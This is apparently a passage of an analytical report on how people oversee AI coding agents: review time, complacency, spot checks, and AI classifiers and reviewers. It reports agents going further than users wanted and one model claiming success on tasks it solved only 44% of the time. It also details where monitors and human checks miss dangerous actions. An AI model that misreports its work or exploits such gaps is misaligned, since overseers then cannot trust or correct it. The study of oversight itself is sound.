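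These developers rarely watched an agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and some suspected a problem only when a run took unusually long. This suggests that not every interruption is a sign of close attention. Correcting an agent partway through often failed. One developer's agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A log would record that as one intervention, even though the developer had to repeat much of the work of delegating the task.

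They could leave agents alone partly because they had already planned the work and split it into small parts. One developer had decided that criticising every step was too slow, so they settled the product requirements, technical specification, design and full plan with the agent before it wrote any code. Another had an agent research the problem, questioned it until it had enough context, then had another agent turn the result into instructions for the coding agent. A job prepared this way may need no interruptions, but much of the oversight has taken place before the agent starts.

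More preparation is not always worth the effort. Developers told the researchers that they couldn't always predict how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved. Instructions were also hard to write because developers had to state requirements that a colleague would already know, such as that the code had to be secure and easy to maintain.

The developers discussed reviewing the agent's finished work more than any other kind of oversight. How much they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, but found it slow to change even a font size in agent-written code, because they had not written it and understood it only superficially. A third said they could review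 their own code much faster than anyone else's.

People who stop writing code can therefore expect to read it more slowly, which raises the time per review (v) unless they read less of it. Some of the developers did read less, relying on the plan or the test results instead. The interviews cannot show whether they missed more errors as a result.

With only seventeen participants, most of them at one company, the study cannot show how common any of these habits are. The participants also used agents from summer 2025 and mostly gave them small tasks.

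### One approval for three days' work

Agents can now complete far longer tasks than the ones developers delegated. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour.

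The estimates for long tasks are rough. In March 2026, the best model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long they would take a person. METR has since added more long tasks, but estimating human times is still a problem.

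If an agent does 27 hours' worth of work before anyone looks at it, one approval covers more than three working days, but that doesn't make the approval quick. Suppose a developer can hand over a 27-hour job either as 27 one-hour tasks or all at once. Each small task takes five minutes to explain and 15 minutes to review. The large one takes an hour to plan, and reviewing it still takes 15 minutes per hour of work.

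| Human time | 27 one-hour tasks | One 27-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and planning | 2.25 hours | 1 hour |
| Review | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Total | 9 hours | 7.75 hours |
| Total if one task has a fault and the developer rereads that task after the fix | 9.25 hours | 14.5 hours |

The number of approvals falls from 27 to one, but human time falls by only 14%. Even that saving disappears if the developer reads about a fifth more slowly, which is likely when they see none of the work until the end. If a single fault means they have to read everything again, the large task takes much more of their time. It would still save time if the developer could see what the fix had changed and recheck only that in less than an hour and a half.

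Failures on long tasks also take people more time to fix. A model fails half of the tasks at the limit of its time horizon. If a person had to redo each failed 27-hour job by hand, they would spend an average of 13.5 hours per job attempted, on top of planning and review.

These calculations assume the developer has to read the work. If a test can show whether the result is right, a 27-hour task may take no longer to check than a one-hour task. METR's longest time horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the longest tasks agents can manage are those where human review matters least. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

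In ordinary work, people still mostly delegate shorter tasks. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests people were also becoming more willing to let the agent run.

Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At a similar success rate, METR's task length is about nine times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements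 are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark.

Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A team that knows only the average will supervise some tasks too much and others too little. If it knows its agents' record on each kind of task, it can supervise the reliable ones lightly and save its time for the rest.

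### How often people are still needed

Google has some of the most capable agents. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The report concludes that AI is automating parts of AI research but that humans remain involved.

This figure is compatible with the falling number of interventions at Anthropic because the two measure different things. Google's is the share of changes that needed any human help, whether it took a minute or a day, while Anthropic's is the average number of interventions per session. If interventions came at random, cutting that average by more than a third, from 5.4 to 3.3, would lower the share of sessions with at least one intervention only from more than 99% to 96%. By the same reasoning, an average of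 about two interventions per change would be enough to produce Google's 88%.

Real interventions cluster on difficult tasks, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But they show why a high share of changes with human involvement is weak evidence against a fall in oversight per task. The other 12% of changes were not necessarily free of oversight either, because someone may still have had to approve a change that needed no steering.

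### When fewer interventions save time

Small increases in planning or review time can cancel the time people save by intervening less. If each intervention takes two minutes, the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session saves about four minutes. Five more minutes of planning would cancel that, and so would a 5% longer review for a team whose reviews take an hour and a half, like the one in the earlier model of demand.

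The time saving is more likely to be real when a quick test can show whether the result is right, when the person knows the code, or when one plan serves many similar tasks. The METR pilot met the first condition, and it timed all the human work, so moving work from one stage to another could not have looked like a saving. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where colleagues had to read the code, review labour per resolved issue rose by about a quarter even as agents improved.

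Supervision is most likely to have moved to the end of the task when only a person can judge the result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. On a task like that, an agent could work for days without interruption, and people would still have to read everything it produced to find out that none of it was useful.

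## Do people still catch errors when there is more to check?

A reviewer who stops paying attention can finish as quickly as one who has become more skilled, so reviewers may be missing errors when their hours fall. Researchers studying industrial plants and aircraft raised this problem decades before people supervised AI agents.

### What automation leaves people to do

The best-known account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run automated industrial plants. Engineers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to, so the operators are left with the rest, which tends to be the difficult part. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

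Taking over from a machine requires skills that watching it doesn't exercise. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a reliable machine may handle its rare failures like a beginner. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* highlights the final irony in Bainbridge's paper, that the systems that most rarely need human help can require the greatest investment in human skill.

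A code reviewer needs to know what correct code looks like, and people learn that largely by writing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the judgement needed to oversee them. Some of their evidence is early or self-reported, so it is uncertain how fast this happens. People may also never have had the skill, as when they ask an agent for a program in a language they have never used. Bainbridge assumed that people had once done each automated task by hand, but Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, points out that many of today's systems never had a manual version.

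### Why reliable machines get less attention

Watching a machine for errors is hard even for people who have kept their skills. Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable machine less than its errors warrant. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency where several tasks competed for a person's attention. According to Hendrick, they also distinguished between failing to notice that a machine has gone wrong and following its wrong advice, two errors that come from trusting it too much. Both experts and novices made these errors. Training and experience alone did not prevent them, because the cause was a lack of attention rather than knowledge.

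Because people delegate to agents to free themselves for other tasks, their attention is usually divided. Frequent permission requests can make this worse by causing what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high rate of auto-approve among experienced users could therefore reflect earned trust, fatigue or both.

It is sensible to check a reliable machine less, up to a point, but more faults can get through in total if the volume of work grows. Suppose an agent gets one piece of work in ten wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Out of 100 pieces, two faults reach customers. A better agent then gets only one piece in fifty wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches just 20% of the faults. Now 1.6 faults per 100 pieces reach customers, slightly fewer than before. If the team also orders five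 times as many pieces, eight faults reach customers, four times the original number.

### When skipping the check makes sense to the worker

People may also stop checking after weighing the costs correctly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it and accept whatever comes back. Doing it by hand costs the worker's own effort. Delegating it costs

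running the AI + checking + (chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of redoing the task)

The worker weighs the effort of checking against what they personally gain from success and lose from failure. The employer usually has more to gain and lose.

Suppose a worker can do a task by hand in an hour and always gets it right. Running the AI takes none of the worker's time, but the AI is wrong one time in five. A check takes 15 minutes. An error that gets through causes the worker trouble equivalent to 160 minutes of work.

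| What the worker does | Working time | Expected trouble from errors | Total cost to the worker | Tasks that end with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it by hand | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min | 0% |
| Delegates without checking | 0 min | 32 min | 32 min | 20% |
| Delegates and checks, catching 74% of errors | 23.9 min | 8.3 min | 32.2 min | 5.2% |
| Delegates and checks, catching 76% of errors | 24.1 min | 7.7 min | 31.8 min | 4.8% |

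A worker who can catch 76% of errors does best by checking every task, while one who can catch 74% does best by checking none. This two-point drop in ability therefore raises the share of tasks that end with an error from about 5% to 20%. Judged by hours alone, the worker who never checks would look far more efficient.

That worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the odds, and gains the equivalent of 12 seconds per task by skipping the check. If each error harms the employer by the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, the employer loses about two hours per task, even after counting the working time saved.

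The sudden switch happens because the check in the example is all or nothing. In the main version of the model, workers can check as lightly as they like and they catch the most errors in the first few minutes, so checking effort shrinks gradually to zero as ability falls. That version does have an abrupt switch, but it is from working by hand to delegating. A jump between checked and unchecked delegation appears in two variants, one where a light check finds almost nothing and one where even a light check takes a lot of effort. Both seem realistic for agents' work, because reviewers often have to understand what a change is for before they can see any fault in it.

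A better AI system can also make the results worse. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75%. Some workers who are fast but poor at checking do best working by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking becomes worthwhile for some of them, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. If the AI stays at 65% but these workers believe it has reached 70%, they also switch to delegating, and their success rate falls to 65%.

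The model also covers workers who are short of time. They may not have time to do the work by hand or to check it carefully, and can then finish only by delegating without checking. Time pressure is the clearest reason to expect more errors to slip through as volume grows, because a longer queue leaves less time for each piece.

Huang and colleagues did not test these predictions, but they show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician agreed with a panel of experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of the cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 39.5%, taking about a third less time per case. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The drop from working alone amounts to two cases, too few to draw conclusions about clinicians in general, but recording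 only the time would have made the change look like a success.

### A defect that passes the tests

An experiment with a coding agent shows how people miss errors even when they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For another two, it wrote faulty code that failed an automatic test, with a comment pointing out the problem. For the remaining two, it wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the test but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew beforehand that the test covered only basic functions.

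In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In most of the others they had done some checking, as the researchers found when they traced how far each attempt got:

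| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind. The most common failure was checking only things that weren't relevant. In five tasks, people had the evidence in front of them but did not recognize what it meant.

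This complicates one remedy that Huang and colleagues consider, in which employers reward checking that they can observe. In this experiment, employers would have rewarded checking on 65 tasks, but the defect remained at the end of 37 of them.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better indicator, as tasks in which people found the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. That gap doesn't prove that longer checks catch more defects, because the successful attempts also include time spent on repairs. But a manager who compared only the time per task would have preferred the people who missed the defect.

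More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since skill at the underlying work helped people catch the machine's mistakes.

Feedback also seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they were no more likely than before to make extra checks. Some of the gain may have come from learning that the tasks contained traps.

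Alertness after a visible failure may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as a hint. If it holds up, a reliable agent's rare failures would do little to keep its reviewers alert.

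The experiment may overstate or understate how much people miss at work. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, so participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious. But failure had no consequences, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate for human review.

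The share of agents' work that people review can overstate how many errors they catch. If a team reviewed half its agents' work and its reviewers caught 39% of the silent defects in what they read, it would catch about a fifth of all the silent defects. Many teams may review less than half, because many agent-written pull requests on GitHub have no recorded review.

### Showing people what the agent did

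Better displays might help people find errors without spending more time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser for a person and keeps a log of its steps with screenshots.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the agent and its user together got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza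 order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket held two.

People found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. In a second study, people used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. The list also took longest, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks.

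People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price. The flowchart made the plan easy to follow but hid the mistakes the agent made in carrying it out.

The final study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

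| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, and it came from rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they caught no more errors with the new one.

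People caught as many errors with the new display in slightly less time, but with so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who feels surer of a wrong answer is less likely to look again or ask a colleague. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to this confidence, since a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had logged it as complete.

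This research and the experiment with silent defects both show that people miss many errors even with a handful of tasks and several minutes for each, but neither varied how much people had to check. The evidence that people miss more as the load grows comes from older research on complacency and from theory, and nobody has measured how large the effect is for people overseeing AI agents.

### The strain of close oversight

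Reviewers also get tired, so they may not pay competent attention for all the hours they spend reviewing. The main evidence comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by BCG and the University of California, Riverside. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose work with AI required closer oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers who used up to three AI tools said the tools made them more productive, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

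Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users say they have experienced "brain fry," the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Hendrick, these users made major errors 39% more often than those who had not experienced it.

These are correlations between people's own answers, so they don't show that oversight caused the strain. Close oversight is probably more common in demanding jobs, which would tire people with or without AI. Someone who is already exhausted may also find the same amount of checking heavier. The question about brain fry named AI as the cause of the fatigue, so nobody could report the fatigue without blaming AI. BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject.

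People in the survey who used AI to get rid of routine, repetitive tasks reported less burnout. If the strain comes from close checking rather than from AI itself, AI's effect on a worker depends on which part of the job remains. Someone who no longer fills in forms has an easier day, but someone who used to write reports and now judges twenty of them may have a harder one. Routine work also used to give people a rest between difficult decisions, which they lose when they spend the whole day reviewing.

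### Putting attention where errors are costly

Dissanayake and colleagues want people to recognise when the evidence in front of them is too weak to rely on, and to look harder then. They reject more checking of everything, which the experiments might seem to call for, because "exhaustive review would forfeit the point of delegation".

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a team's agents produce 100 changes a week, ten of which affect payments, and one change in ten is faulty. A fault in a payment change takes 50 hours to fix, and any other fault takes one hour. Reviewing a change takes half an hour and catches half the faults.

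| What the team reviews | Hours of review | Expected hours of damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 changes | 50 | 29.5 |
| Ten changes chosen at random | 5 | 3 |
| The ten payment changes | 5 | 25 |

Reviewing all of the agents' work takes this team more time than it saves, and so does reviewing a random tenth. If the team switches from reviewing everything to reviewing only the payment changes, it cuts its oversight hours by 90%, still avoids most of the damage, and is better off. Falling hours and low coverage are therefore not signs of failure by themselves.

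Before the main experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the system succeed repeatedly. One said they would not use AI's output directly for anything important.

Checking high-stakes tasks more closely works well when people know the stakes in advance, as they usually do with payments. It is much harder to pick out the work most likely to be wrong, because a silent defect looks like correct work. People in these studies used passing tests, a sensible plan, a neatly ticked checklist and their own confidence as cues, but none of these reliably separated good work from bad. A reviewer who decides what to read closely by how it looks may skip the pieces that need attention.

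The person checking may also have less to lose from an error than others do. In the earlier example, the worker lost 160 minutes to an error and the employer lost 1,000. An error can also harm someone outside the firm, such as a passenger whose seat an agent cancels. Workers who sensibly match their checking to their own losses will then check too little, so someone responsible for the larger losses needs to decide which work people must read.

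To find out whether shorter oversight is a saving, a firm would have to compare the cost of the errors that got through before and after the change. This is slow for the most serious errors, because they are rare. If one piece in a thousand causes serious harm and a team accepts 100 pieces a week, it will see about five such cases in a year. If its reviewers became half as alert and the number doubled to about ten, the team still could not be sure after a full year that the increase wasn't chance, and by then it would probably be using a different agent.

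## Can spot checks, automatic tests and AI reviewers keep human review small?

The team in the last example cut its review hours by 90% by reading only the payment changes, but if agents made ten times as many of those changes, people would have ten times as many to read. To hold hours steady as output grows, a team has to check a sample of the work or have a machine check it.

### Checking a sample

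Factories faced this problem long before AI. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how many items an inspector must test before accepting a whole batch. Sampling is the only option when a test destroys the item, as firing a cartridge does.

Suppose a share d of the items is faulty and the inspector picks k of them at random (k is now a number of samples, not repair time). The chance of finding at least one faulty item is

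1 − (1 − d)^k

If 2% of the items are faulty, 150 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. The size of the batch does not appear in the formula, so 150 samples are enough for a thousand items or a million. The fault rate matters a great deal:

| Share of pieces with a fault | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Review time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 14.5 hours |
| 1 in 50 | about 150 | 75 hours |
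| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

Sampling therefore keeps review hours from growing with output. If a team's output grows from 1,000 pieces to 100,000, the share it must check to detect a 2% fault rate falls from 15% to 0.15%, and the review still takes 75 hours.

A sample can show that a batch has faults, but people still have to find and fix the faults outside the sample. In a batch of 10,000 pieces with a 2% fault rate, a sample of 150 would contain about three of the 200 faulty pieces. A factory can send a bad batch back to the supplier, but a software team may already have built other features on top of the faulty changes.

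The formula also works only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only 39% of faults, as in the experiment with silent defects, checking 150 samples gives a 69% chance of noticing one, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 380 samples.

Sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 deletes customer records, a sample of 150 changes has a 1.5% chance of including such a deletion. A team whose agents make 100 changes a week would have to review every change for almost six years to collect a sample of 30,000, and a deletion would probably happen before then.

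Faults that occur only in particular cases are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent gets every refund in a foreign currency wrong, and one change in 500 involves such refunds. A random sample of 150 changes has only a 26% chance of including any of them. A team can sample those changes separately, but only if it already suspects that they might be a problem.

The samples must also be independent. If a reviewer takes all 150 samples from one session in which the agent misunderstood the project, they may all share the same mistake. A clean sample is weak evidence about later work if the agent's maker has since replaced the underlying model.

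Small random samples contain too few defects to measure how well an automatic checker works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 pieces of work, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the checker's measured success rate by 50 percentage points. Somebody has to collect a larger set of known defects to test the checker on.

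### Asking people only about risky actions

Routing by risk means letting harmless actions go ahead and asking people only about consequential or irreversible ones. The best-documented example is Claude Code, whose users approved 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects many people approved them by reflex.

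In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (a separate AI model) decides whether to allow the riskier actions. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project, go to the classifier.

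The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders only those. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It also allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

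Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully. Few people seem to do that. In a later test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one of the permission requests they saw was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier caught 89% of the same commands. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

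The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is unusually direct evidence that people overseeing an agent catch less as they check more, although testers who clicked quickly may have been the most likely to reach 50 requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high.

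People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many who reject a plan may simply want a different approach, but they must have read it to know that.

Auto mode removes approvals but may add reviews. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Business customers who adopted auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests, though they may already have been keener users. If a team reviews 20 pull requests a week for half an hour each, a 25% increase adds two and a half hours of review a week. At ten seconds per approval, auto mode saves the team time overall only if it used to approve more than 900 requests a week.

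Projects also decide how to review finished work based on its risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactors (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the share was 8% to 14% for every type.

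Leaving tests unread is questionable, because if an agent writes a test that accepts the wrong answer and nobody reads it, every later change can pass with the same fault. A good automatic test takes human time once and then checks every later change with almost no further effort. It can also catch agents that wrongly report success. Jarmak describes one model that submitted work in every trial but had solved the problem in only 44% of them, according to an outside test.

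### Letting AI review the work

An AI reviewer can read every change as soon as it arrives, and on GitHub it is often the only reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that only 39% of AI agents' pull requests in popular projects had a recorded review, and that AI was the only reviewer for 59% of those. People therefore took part in the recorded review of about 16% of all the agents' pull requests.

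*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 public projects. Each project had moved from human review to simpler AI reviewers that comment on a change, then to agents that can also look up the surrounding code and run tools. The researchers measured the time from opening a pull request to the final decision, divided by the size of the change.

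In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code once agents arrived. In those that took up agents rapidly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. Projects that had relied heavily on the simpler reviewers saw no significant change. These figures measure elapsed time, not hours of work. Dividing time by the size of the change also makes large changes look quicker to review, and reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes.

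Decisions came faster, but the reviews were not consistently better. Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone, and in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the difference came from the sign for relying on one reviewer, which appears almost automatically when a project has a single AI tool read everything. The study did not count defects, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers missed more of them.

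Where agents led the review, they usually summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project accepted the change. Such a reply takes very little time, but it isn't much of a check. Where people commented first and a simpler AI reviewer joined in, the median number of human comments was four, compared with two in reviews without AI.

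AI reviewers create work partly by making poor suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. That is about six AI suggestions for each one adopted, compared with fewer than two human suggestions.

False alarms determine how much time an AI reviewer can save. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of computer-chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If people read only what the AI reviewer rejected, and ten of 100 changes were faulty, they would read about 12 changes at the lowest false-alarm rate and about 63 at the highest.

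### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If an agent's work contains 100 faults and each of two AI reviewers catches 80% of them, four faults get through when the reviewers' misses are independent. When both miss the same faults, 20 get through, as many as with one reviewer. Similarly, if an agent misreads a requirement and the AI reviewer misreads it in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistake.

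AI models often make the same mistakes. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Random picks from three wrong answers would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the study behind the 60% figure, also had models grade one another's answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same error. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

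Using a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge, from several vendors, and found that their errors still coincided. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewer's ability seemed to matter more than which company made it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and revised code by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke five working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised Claude's code, it fixed three and broke 13. GPT-5.5 did better with its own code, fixing 21 programs and breaking six.

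Most projects that use AI to review AI-written code don't seek an independent reviewer. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined 248,641 pull requests with this kind of review, and 84% had a review from the same product that wrote the code. An AI reviewer can still catch careless mistakes, but people need to check separately that the work does what they asked for.

### Checking a review instead of writing one

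Scientific journals and conferences face a similar shortage of reviewers. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose that people and AI check each other's reviews. Two people would review a paper and an AI system would check their reviews. An AI system would also write a review of its own, which two other people would check. Their comparison of reviewer hours looks like this if a full review takes four hours and checking one takes an hour and a half:

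| Design | Human work per paper | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four people review the paper | 4 reviews | 16 |
| Four people review it and four others check their reviews | 4 reviews and 4 checks | 22 |
| People and AI check each other | 2 reviews and 2 checks | 11 |

The mixed design saves time whenever checking a review takes less time than writing one. The whole saving comes from dropping two human reviews. This frees eight hours, three of which people then spend checking the AI.

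Wang and colleagues tried the design on one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. All four people who checked the AI's review found this easier than reviewing a paper themselves. They reported how hard the job was, but not how long it took. Two of them rated the paper without consulting it, which may be partly why they found the job easier. The four ratings were close together, at 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed because they had all read the same AI review, which made their opinions less independent than those of four people who had each read the paper.

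The AI system found problems in all four human reviews. When the researchers had it check its own review, it found none.

The effect on editors is uncertain. They would have more judgements to weigh, but the checks might make weak judgements easier to spot. The experienced editor in the trial found the job neither easier nor harder. Small changes could matter because one editor handles many papers. An editor who spent 15 more minutes on each of 20 papers would work five more hours, even though the reviewers had saved 100 hours.

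### Proofs that a computer can check

Automatic checks can replace human review most completely in mathematics. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. A person reading one line a second would need about two working years just to read those lines.

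OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes hundreds of new mathematical results that the company published in October 2026, many of them with Lean proofs. People don't have to follow the Lean proofs line by line to know that they are correct. By November, three of the papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians.

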